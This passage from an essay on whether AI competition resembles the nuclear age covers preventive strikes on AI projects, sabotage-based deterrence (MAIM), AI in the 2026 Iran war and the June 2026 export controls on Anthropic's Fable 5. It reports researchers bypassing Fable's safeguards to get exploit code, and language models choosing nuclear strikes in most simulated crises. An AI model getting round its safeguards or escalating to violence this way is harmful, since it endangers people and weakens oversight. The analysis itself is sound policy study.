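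Nobody knows how much a lead in AI is worth, partly because that depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose one country's AI is six months ahead of its rival's on some useful measure of capability. If the measure doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable. If AI takes over most AI research and the measure doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes it 64 times as capable.

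A country that is behind might also be content to stay behind for a while. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Karl Mueller of RAND (not the Mueller who wrote *Atomic Obsession*) suggests that China might let American companies build artificial general intelligence first and then copy them, because it expects to be better at putting AI to use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could effectively control AI that belongs to a private company. A government that thought this way would rather steal from an American lab than bomb it.

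Rivals find it hard to judge each other's progress in AI. Satellites can photograph data centers, but a better training method may exist only on a few researchers' computers. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) reports that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having spent much less than American labs did on comparable models. Still, AI is less secret than the Soviet missile program was. Companies release models that anyone can test because they want customers, and leading Chinese firms publish many of theirs outright.

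Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, who both contributed to the 2025 collection, disagree about whether a faster race would help. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before anyone has very advanced AI, when each side has to guess what the other can do. She thinks a quick, open race would shorten that period. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies and governments cut corners on safety and security when they are afraid of losing. Kreps's remedy requires openness as well as speed, but rivals who expect the winner to gain a decisive advantage have good reasons to hide what they are doing.

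### When would a state attack a rival's AI project?

The most direct route from competition over AI to war is a preventive attack, like Israel's strikes on reactors in Iraq and Syria. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash ask when leaders might try one to stop or keep hold of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) quotes the four variables from the published version of the study in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*. The variables are the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

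A simple formula shows how these variables interact:

gain from attacking = chance the rival would use its lead to dominate × chance the attack prevents this × loss from being dominated

Leaders who reason this way attack only if the gain is larger than the cost. The numbers below are invented.

| What leaders believe | Chance rival would dominate | Chance attack works | Loss | Gain | Cost | Attack? |
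|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI will bring sudden, decisive power | 60% | 50% | 100 | 30 | 20 | Yes |
| The same, but the rival has spread out its data centers | 60% | 20% | 100 | 12 | 20 | No |
| The same, but AI's military value grows slowly | 60% | 50% | 30 | 9 | 20 | No |
| The same, but the rival seems less hostile | 20% | 50% | 100 | 10 | 20 | No |
| The same, but an attack could start a nuclear war | 60% | 50% | 100 | 30 | 60 | No |

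In this example, changing any one of the leaders' beliefs is enough to prevent the attack. This fits the conclusion of the study's published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. The probability is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first.

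The study also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI is stronger, knows the technology works, and may be able to use it in the attack. A trailing state would have to attack a stronger opponent over a danger that might never arrive.

History is somewhat reassuring about the two main competitors, the United States and China. Both have nuclear weapons, whereas Iraq, Syria and Iran had none when others bombed their nuclear sites, so the last row of the table describes them best. This history is a weaker guide to covert cyberattacks, which might delay a rival's project without killing anyone. Because leaders would have much less to lose from such an attack, they might try it even for a small gain.

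Many people doubt that AI will produce the sudden shift in power that would make an attack tempting. James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the Kreps and colleagues collection, points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm is useless until someone has built the factories, trained the troops and made thousands of small decisions about how to use it. Karl Mueller expects integrating AGI into major economies and armed forces to take more than a few years. If they are right, a country that is behind would have time to catch up, and no single moment would look like the last chance to act.

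But a slow shift can still lead to war if leaders think it will end badly for them. In 1914 some German generals wanted a war soon because they expected Russia to be too strong within a few years. Leaders also act on beliefs that may be wrong. Clark observes that this puts people who advise governments in an awkward position, because persuading leaders that AI will transform the world could make them more willing to attack. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty could make the pressure to attack especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks over an unclear danger.

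### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of attack could keep the peace. It predicts that states will not allow a rival to gain sole control of superintelligence, which it defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If any state made a bid for dominance, the paper argues, its rivals would sabotage the project, and since every state would know this, none would try. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

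The sabotage could start small and escalate. Spies would first find out what the rival was doing. Insiders or hackers might then secretly damage a model's training so that the model turned out worse than expected. If that failed, the attacker could openly disrupt a data center's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data center. To limit escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree in advance on which actions provoke which responses, place data centers far from cities, and use inspections to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary commercial service.

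The proposal depends on each side being able to tell when the other is close to superintelligence. The 2025 AI Frontiers essay argues that they probably could not. Counting chips and data centers would miss an advance in algorithms, a breakthrough might come faster than spies could report it, and the United States alone has at least a dozen labs developing leading models. The spying would also cause friction, because the same agents who check on a rival's progress could steal its work.

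Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose a rival is close to a breakthrough in 5% of the periods analysts examine. If analysts recognize 80% of the real cases and wrongly raise the alarm in 10% of the others, they raise a true alarm in 4% of periods and a false one in 9.5%, so about seven in ten alarms are false. If leaders ignored most alarms to avoid attacking by mistake, they would also miss some real breakthroughs.

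Brundage is more hopeful about monitoring. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and each chip can do only a limited number of calculations per second, so inspectors could in principle ask a country to account for most of its computing power. Special hardware might confirm what the chips were doing without revealing trade secrets. But these methods need years of research and diplomacy, and they could still miss a more efficient way to train a model.

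The targets also have to be within reach. Large data centers are easy to find and hard to protect. Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, although it did so as part of a wider war and not to slow down AI. But destroying a data center doesn't destroy a model if there is a copy elsewhere. Secret cyberattacks rely on flaws that the victim hasn't found, and a country well ahead in AI would probably be better at finding those in its own systems. The threat of sabotage could therefore weaken just as the leader got close to dominance.

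States would also need a clear red line. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the dangers of superintelligence, treats deterrence as a threat to punish anyone who crosses a line that both sides understand. It argues that the sabotage proposal does not yet meet the conditions for deterrence to work. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND similarly objects that no obvious threshold separates acceptable progress from a bid for dominance. Everyone would know if a country used a nuclear weapon, but a country would probably automate its AI research gradually, and its rivals could argue at every step about whether it had gone too far.

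Mazarr also thinks the threat is not credible, since a government would have to risk a major war to stop something that might be harmless. He prefers mutual restraint and making societies more resilient. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to make its AI industry and armed forces harder to cripple, however fast AI progresses. An advantage of resilience is that a country can build it without an agreement. Restraint usually requires trust, and the essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* warns that leaders may refuse to give up national autonomy even when global coordination requires it.

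*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to the critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival made its lead in AI insurmountable. On this view, states would be tempted to sabotage each other in any case, and the practical question is how to make that less dangerous. This is a good argument for hotlines and agreed rules, but a weaker one for preparing attacks, because if the prediction is wrong, the preparations could create the danger they are supposed to control.

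### The missing second strike

Nuclear deterrence became more stable when both sides had second-strike capability, because neither could save itself by attacking first. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts this assured retaliation with the proposal for mutual sabotage of AI. AI has no equivalent of second-strike capability, although there are a few candidates.

One deterrent is the ability to sabotage in return. A country that loses its data centers still has hackers and missiles it can use against the attacker's. But this may not deter a country that is losing the race. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning and its rival 20%. If each wrecks the other's project and they start again as equals, the rival's chance rises to 50%. Neither side could gain like this from a nuclear war between countries that can destroy each other.

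Hidden copies and spare data centers are another candidate, since they would let a project survive an attack. They would reduce the temptation to attack, which is why RAND's researchers recommend dispersed and protected data centers. But they would also undermine deterrence by sabotage as Hendrycks and colleagues describe it, which depends on each side's project staying vulnerable. Protecting nuclear forces makes a threat to retaliate more believable, whereas protecting an AI project doesn't threaten the other side and may alarm a rival that was counting on being able to stop the project.

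The lack of a second strike could make a crisis more dangerous. The 2025 AI Frontiers essay describes leaders who decide to attack a rival first because they think it will attack them if it believes they are close to superintelligence. Schelling described the same reciprocal fear for nuclear weapons, but here it would involve data centers instead of missile silos.

The nuclear weapons that the United States and China already have would do the most to discourage either country from bombing the other's data centers. Competition over AI is therefore probably less likely to cause a major war than the nuclear rivalry was in its early years, when neither side had forces that were sure to survive an attack. This deterrent could fail if AI made nuclear forces easier to destroy.

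### Could AI expose nuclear forces?

Submarines at sea and missiles on trucks are hard to destroy mainly because they are hard to find. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI could help find them by picking out faint signs in huge amounts of sensor data. That could make a first strike tempting again, especially for a country with good missile defenses.

The attack would have to work almost perfectly. If AI gave the attacker a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines at sea, and those chances were independent, the attack would destroy all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup>). At least one would survive the other 40% of the time, and one submarine can destroy many cities. But the chances may not be independent. If AI found a general way to track submarines, it would probably find nearly all of them, much as one event triggered most of the arming steps in the bomb at Goldsboro.

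Fearon thinks such an attack will remain too risky. It would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and no country could test it in realistic conditions, so even a superintelligent adviser could not reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender can also use decoys, move its weapons at random, or keep submarines where enemy ships can't follow, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. Fearon draws on Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that combining all the sensor data may be too hard for any computer.

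He is equally skeptical about a perfect missile defense. A country that no longer trusted its missiles could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory in advance, as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

Fearon's argument is convincing for countries with large, varied forces and time to adapt. It is less reassuring for countries with few weapons, or if AI improves faster than governments can build new submarines and launchers. He accepts that AI might make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed, which could make each side more afraid of the other in a severe crisis. Attempts to restore deterrence can be dangerous too. Russia developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself, partly because it was worried about American missile defenses. AI could therefore revive the nuclear arms race even if a first strike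 never became practical.

More recent work has not settled the question. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), a RAND team that includes Geist, treat hiding versus finding as one of four military contests that AI could reshape. AI also helps the side that hides, because it can design better decoys and plan less predictable movements.

### Less time and worse advice

AI could also make it harder for leaders to recognize a false alarm. The 2026 AI Frontiers essay says leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning and decide how to respond. Hypersonic gliders, which use AI to maneuver around sensors and defenses, could cut this to less than ten minutes.

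In Barrett and colleagues' model, cutting the time to decide from 16 minutes to six raises the share of alarms still unresolved at the deadline from about 1% to about 18%. But AI could also speed up the checking, and if it halved the average time needed to check an alarm, the share would fall to about 3%. Gliders also launch on ordinary rockets, and satellites can detect those launches, so the loss of time would mainly affect confirmation by radar.

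Researchers at King's College London had language models make the decisions in simulated crises, and the models chose to use nuclear weapons in 95% of the simulations. But a model in a war game may treat the exercise as fiction, and the researchers had given the models a power that no government is likely to hand over. A US law calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. A study of more than 9,000 published AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions, though the most secret projects would presumably not have been published. The AI Frontiers essay adds that political leaders have too much confidence in their own judgment to let a machine decide for them.

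Bad advice could still reach leaders indirectly. A president who would never ask a chatbot whether to launch may rely on officers who use AI to interpret satellite images or judge an enemy's intentions. If warning centers still weigh such judgments as heavily as NORAD did in the Cold War, a mistaken AI assessment could matter as much as a false radar signal. People in a hurry also tend to settle on the first ideas they hear, so Kennedy's advisers might have settled on bombing Cuba in 1962 if they had had less time.

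Obedience would help only a little here, because misleading data or enemy deception can cause an obedient system to make mistakes too. The same problems affect ordinary military operations, where governments have been much quicker to use AI.

### AI in the war on Iran

The 2026 war on Iran is the largest known military use of AI so far. According to the 2026 AI Frontiers essay, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, an average of about 360 a day, and Israel struck thousands more. Both used AI to analyze targets and track their own forces. Iran used it to aim at tankers and American helicopters.

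Much of the reporting concerns Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that helps the US military find and select targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One American strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports, citing US officials, attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

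Much of this is still in dispute. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports Palantir's response that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

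People could have checked the targets even at that speed. A thousand in a day is one every 86 seconds, so seven officers working at once could spend about ten minutes on each. Whether reviewers had accurate information and were free to reject a target matters more, and we can't tell from the public record.

If the main cause was an old entry in a database, an obedient system could have made the same mistake, because it would have attacked what its controllers told it to attack. Without AI, the United States might have struck fewer targets, or it might have struck as many with less care. The war shows that a state can use AI to kill on a scale that no terrorist group has matched. But the quarrel with Iran began long before the competition over AI and was partly about nuclear weapons, so the war isn't evidence that such competition causes wars.

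### Does war still come first?

One study does rank war above the other dangers from AI that obeys people. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, written for the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, looks at catastrophes that follow from human decisions and leaves out those in which AI acts against its operators. Samuel Martin's conclusions are:

| Danger | Plausibility | Severity |
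|---|---|---|
| War | Moderate | High |
| A lasting worldwide dictatorship | Low | Moderate to high |
| Gradual breakdown of society, including terrorism with new weapons | High | Moderate to low |

Martin puts war first because it has a clear route to mass destruction, some destabilizing technologies seem possible soon, and new technologies have often done their worst damage in wars. The undated study cites a paper from June 2023, so it can't be older than that. It builds on a 2019 survey of researchers, done before chatbots such as ChatGPT existed. Those researchers had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale that went up to 7.

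Martin gave each scenario scores from 1 to 10 and says they rest on "initial intuition and judgement". Small changes could alter the order. For example, if war scored 5 for likelihood and 8 for severity, and breakdown scored 8 and 4, multiplying the scores would give war 40 and breakdown 32. One more point of severity for breakdown would make them equal. Severity here means the chance of permanently ruining humanity's future, so an attack that killed a million people might score low.

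Martin's ranking relies partly on historical precedent, so it is not independent evidence that the nuclear ranking will hold for AI. Someone who doubts that the nuclear age is a good guide has the same reason to doubt the part of Martin's case that relies on precedent.

Fearon reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He expects nuclear weapons to keep deterring major wars, and thinks advanced AI's larger effect on physical security will be to give individuals and small groups access to weapons of mass destruction. States can deter one another from using a biological weapon, and they must also worry about infecting their own people. Like Bostrom, he thinks somebody would release a deadly germ if anyone could make one. Still, he says he is only slightly less worried about states.

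The two views are easier to reconcile if Fearon is right about which danger AI will increase more and Martin is right about which will be larger. The experts' forecast of nuclear war implies at least 24,000 expected deaths a year, and Bunn's estimate of nuclear terrorism implies about 3,400. Suppose, for illustration, that AI made war a quarter more likely and tripled the danger from terrorists. Expected deaths from terrorism would rise by 6,800 and those from war by 6,000, but war would still cause about three times as many deaths. Terrorism would cause as many deaths as war only if AI multiplied the danger from terrorists by nearly nine. That would be a large increase for attacks that need uranium, but it is more plausible for attacks that use a disease.

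## What changes because AI does economic work?

Most countries could go without nuclear weapons without becoming poorer. A warhead produces nothing to sell, and building one takes money and engineers away from other work. A country that went without them gave up some security, but an ally's promise of protection could replace part of it.

Giving up AI would cost a country income every year. Suppose AI adds one percentage point a year to economic growth. If a country did without it for 20 years, its economy would end up about 18% smaller than it could have been (1 ÷ 1.01<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.82). Nobody knows how much AI would really add to growth, but the loss compounds, and no ally is likely to compensate a country for two decades of lost growth.

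### Atoms for Peace

Nuclear power is the nearest parallel from the nuclear age, because it does have economic value. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology under international supervision, a plan that became known as Atoms for Peace. The United States began supplying other countries with research reactors, fuel and training, and the IAEA opened in 1957. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to get them and accepted inspections, and in return they kept the right to civilian nuclear energy.

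These countries could therefore give up nuclear weapons and still use nuclear power. Klyman and Piliero write that the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries. The partners get fuel for ordinary reactors and agree not to enrich uranium or use heavy-water reactors, which are well suited to making plutonium for bombs.

Civilian programs also helped some countries towards a bomb. Canada gave India a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in that reactor, and called the test a peaceful explosion. Exported research reactors left highly enriched uranium in many countries, some of it at poorly guarded sites that worried Bunn.

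Political scientists disagree about whether civilian nuclear programs make weapons programs more likely overall. Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Atomic Assistance* (2012) that countries were more likely to start weapons programs after receiving civilian nuclear aid. Nicholas Miller argued in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that a power program attracts attention from other governments and gives a country more to lose from sanctions. Both could be right, because aid provides skills and equipment, while dependence on foreign fuel lets the supplier threaten to cut it off.

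A similar bargain over AI would offer more, since AI is probably worth much more to an economy than nuclear power. But the supplier could not share the useful capabilities and withhold the dangerous ones, because the same model has both. It could only rent out access and threaten to cut it off, much as a nuclear fuel supplier can stop deliveries.

### A weapon or an industry?

Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz argue against using the nuclear regime as a model for AI in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get without them. Enriched uranium and plutonium meet that condition, but Kahn and Horowitz think nothing in AI does.

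They also think AI is far more general than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and the bomb is still the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and most of its uses have nothing to do with weapons. It might help some countries build weapons of mass destruction, but so would having more people with physics doctorates, and governments don't regulate those degrees as weapons.

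Kahn and Horowitz's last argument is that even one old, crude nuclear weapon changes how other states treat its owner, while an old, crude AI model gives its owner very little, because the value of AI rises gradually with performance. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception, but they consider it an unproven idea. They would rather adapt bodies that already set standards for particular industries, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

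The argument about gradual value also gives a reason for concern, because a government can decide that it has enough warheads but would have no obvious point at which to stop racing on AI.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar view from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and in March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which barred defense contractors from using its models in government work. The analyst Ben Thompson had argued that if a private company had invented nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have had good reason to destroy that company.

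Patel (2026), in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, accepts this for nuclear weapons but not for AI. He writes that a bomb does one thing, whereas AI is closer to industrialization, which changed every part of the economy. By Thompson's logic, nineteenth-century governments could have seized any factory and ruined any owner who refused to cooperate. Industrialization also produced terrible weapons, including poison gas and bomber aircraft. Free societies restricted those weapons and left most industry in private hands.

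Patel's other reason is that several companies can build leading models, so the Pentagon could have hired one of Anthropic's competitors. He concedes that a company should not stay private if it alone could build robot armies and superhuman hackers and might take over the world with them. He and Thompson therefore disagree largely about how many companies will be able to keep up.

The history of industrialization is less reassuring about war than about property. Factories, engines and chemicals spread widely and mostly belonged to private firms, yet states did most of the deliberate killing with them, above all in the two world wars. The major powers also took control of much of their industry during those wars. So a general-purpose technology can be widely available and mostly privately owned while war between states remains its deadliest use. Chakravorti (2026) rejects the industrial comparison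 and compares AI to nuclear weapons instead, because he thinks they pose similar systemic risks and create a similar need for countries to coordinate.

### Rules for chips and for particular uses

A general-purpose technology can still depend on a few scarce parts. TSMC, in Taiwan, dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Nvidia dominates chip design. A reader commenting on *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that governments would want to guard an advanced model's parameters closely because they would be hard to make and easy to steal, unlike any single part of electricity or the internet.

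Kahn and Horowitz agree that chip production is concentrated but expect this to change. Smugglers have already taken advanced Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. They think export controls give a government time, which it has to decide how to use. Khawam (2026) accepts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

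The two positions are close, because a delay can be worthwhile. But criminals can download published models, so chip controls are better suited to the danger from states than to misuse.

Governments can also restrict how people use the technology instead of restricting the technology itself. Patel would ban particular destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, whether a person or a machine carries them out. Klyman and Piliero point to the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which limits how warships behave near one another but not the ships themselves. They also cite a 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal commercial secrets by hacking.

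Such rules work best on governments and companies, which have something to lose. They add little against terrorists, since mass murder is already illegal everywhere. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the US federal government only a narrow path to restricting published models directly.

### The June 2026 export controls

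For 18 days in June 2026, the US government treated two commercial AI models much like weapons. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signs an order for a "voluntary" review of advanced models, which disclaims any licensing requirement |
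| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars all foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic shuts them off for everyone |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organizations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI limits its new GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department withdraws the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

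The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it could comply only by cutting off Americans too.

The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested could write the same code, including older versions of Claude and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, described the bypass as enough to make a working cyber weapon. He said the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

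Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. He found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The law applies most clearly to a model's parameters, because they are the technology itself, but they stay on the company's servers when a customer abroad uses the model.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. The Commerce Department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and customers receive a model's answers without ever seeing the model. The rules also do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though people can work backwards from the program to its source code. This weakens a reply the government might make, that customers can copy a model's abilities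 by collecting its answers. The order also cited a rule about military intelligence in a few named countries but applied it to foreigners from every country. A software company sued on June 23, and the government withdrew the controls a week later.

Many analysts thought the episode mattered more as a warning to other companies. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI's agreement to limit GPT-5.6 was hardly voluntary after what had happened to Anthropic. It warns that a president could use this power to favor a friendly company, or to give one political party early access to a model before an election. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the approvals an "almost vibes-based system". According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the review rules were still secret in October.

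Others were less sympathetic to Anthropic. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Jeremy Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it. Girnus also noted that American attempts to restrict exports of encryption software in the 1990s had mostly failed. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and fair procedures.

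The episode shows that a government can stop a commercial model within hours if it runs on a domestic company's servers, but keeping it off the market is harder. In 1946 Congress gave a new commission ownership of the country's fissile material and made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, and there were no paying customers to object. In 2026 the government was cutting off a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could weaken confidence in the whole American industry. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could help Chinese competitors.

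The controls also applied only to Anthropic. If Kimi K2.7 could write the same code, as Anthropic reports, anyone who wanted that code could still get it.

### Private owners and misuse

The US government paid for the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, and was its only customer. Al Jazeera's *Visualising AI spending* puts the cost at $36 billion in 2024 dollars. AI has received much more money, most of it from private investors. The first two AI rows below come from the company's securities filing, as reported in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The others come from Wachter and Wachter (2026), *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*.

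| | Amount | Compared with the Manhattan Project |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $36 billion | 1 |
| Anthropic's revenue, July to September 2026 | $17 billion | About half |
| Anthropic's committed future spending | $895 billion | About 25 times |
| Capital spending by the five largest US technology firms, 2025 | $380 billion | About 11 times |
| The same firms, 2026 forecast | About $760 billion | About 21 times |

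Anthropic's commitments are for future years, and not all of the technology firms' capital spending goes to AI. The American economy is also much larger than it was in the 1940s. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of US economic output at its peak; the same share today would be about $122 billion a year. The five firms' forecast spending for 2026 is still about six times that.

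Companies that have spent this much need customers. Unlike a government with a nuclear bomb, which has strong reasons to keep it from others, a company with an AI model loses revenue when it turns customers away. Wachter and Wachter warn that the five firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match their spending. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million compared with the quarter before.

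In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Either can make a decision alone that affects millions of others. But when an executive releases a model, the harm depends on what strangers later do with it, whereas nuclear weapons are not released to the public.

Wide sales matter even if almost every customer is harmless. If a model has 300 million customers and one in ten million would use it to kill on a large scale, the company has to stop all 30 of them without driving away the rest.

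Companies do have reasons to prevent misuse, since a disaster traced to their product could ruin them, and a company that runs its own model can watch for misuse. Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5, and accepted that the safeguards would block many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that it keeps customers' data for 30 days to catch attackers, although this puts some customers off. Those customers can move to a less careful competitor, so private ownership probably raises the risk of misuse overall, though by less than you would expect from the number of users.

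### Trade and war

Shared gains from AI could make war more expensive. A war over Taiwan, for example, would probably stop most production of the most advanced chips and damage AI companies in many countries, including China.

Norman Angell made a similar argument before the First World War. He wrote in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that conquest was no longer profitable because modern economies depended so heavily on one another. He was largely right about the cost, but the European powers fought anyway. Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) argues that trade gives leaders a reason to keep the peace if they expect it to continue, but that they may fight before they become weaker if they expect to lose it. For example, Japan attacked the United States in December 1941, a few months after Washington cut off its oil.

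Chip controls slow China's progress, but they also show Chinese leaders that they cannot rely on foreign chips. Supporters of the controls may underestimate this drawback.

An economic lead can also increase what a rival stands to lose by falling behind. In the earlier example of a preventive attack, leaders gained 30 by attacking and lost 20. If war would also destroy trade worth 15 to them, they would lose 35, so they hold back. But if a rival's economic dominance would raise their loss from 100 to 150, the gain from attacking rises to 45 (60% × 50% × 150), so they attack. Which effect is larger probably depends on how evenly countries share the benefits. Two countries that both grow rich from AI have more to lose from a war, while a country that sees itself falling behind has less reason to delay an attack.

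AI's economic value also makes arms control harder. A treaty limiting AI would slow growth on both sides, whereas limits on warheads save money, so leaders would have to be more afraid before they signed it. They would also find it harder to reassure each other. Jervis argued that the security dilemma is milder when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A data center that serves banks and hospitals looks much like one used to plan military operations, and the same building can do both.

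### Harm from lawful use

AI could also do serious harm even when everyone obeys the law and every system does what its user wants. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which the Center for American Progress quotes, calls this kind of danger a systemic risk and gives mass job losses as an example. An employer who replaces ten clerks with software harms a few people, but if a million employers did so in the same year, they could cause a depression that nobody intended. Such a depression fits none of the five routes to catastrophe, and making AI obedient would not prevent it.

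The nuclear age has no close parallel to AI's economic work, because nuclear weapons have no everyday use. Atmospheric tests were legal for years and probably killed hundreds of thousands of people, but governments carried them out to develop weapons. Industrialization is a better parallel. The World Health Organization attributes about 4 million deaths a year to outdoor air pollution, much of it from burning fuel. The experts' forecast implies at least 24,000 expected deaths a year from nuclear war, and air pollution kills more than 150 times that minimum. So the ordinary use of a technology can kill more people than either war or terrorism. But nobody has shown that AI will do this, and the harms people discuss most are lost work and lost freedom, which death counts mostly leave out.

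Patel's main example is surveillance. American law already lets the government buy or obtain much of the data that people share with banks and phone companies, but officials have never had enough staff to go through it all. Patel estimates that having AI look at one frame every ten seconds from each of the country's 100 million security cameras would cost roughly $30 billion a year, or about $315 per camera. He assumes 1,000 tokens (the small units of data that models process) per frame and a price of 10 cents per million tokens. If prices keep falling tenfold each year, as he expects, the total would be about $300 million two years later. These figures leave out the cost of getting the video from the cameras' owners, which could be considerable.

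A company can refuse to help with mass surveillance, but Patel expects open models to be good enough for it by 2028 at the latest. He therefore puts his hope in laws and a norm against mass surveillance, like the one against using nuclear weapons. This norm would be harder to enforce, because everyone would notice a nuclear attack, but surveillance can stay secret for years. The National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records for years before Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013.

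## Did nuclear weapons let their owners rule others, and could obedient AI?

Surveys of nuclear risk rarely cover the use of nuclear weapons to seize power, because nobody has done it and it is hard to see how anyone could. A takeover that killed few people would also fall far below the death tolls these surveys cover.

### The American monopoly

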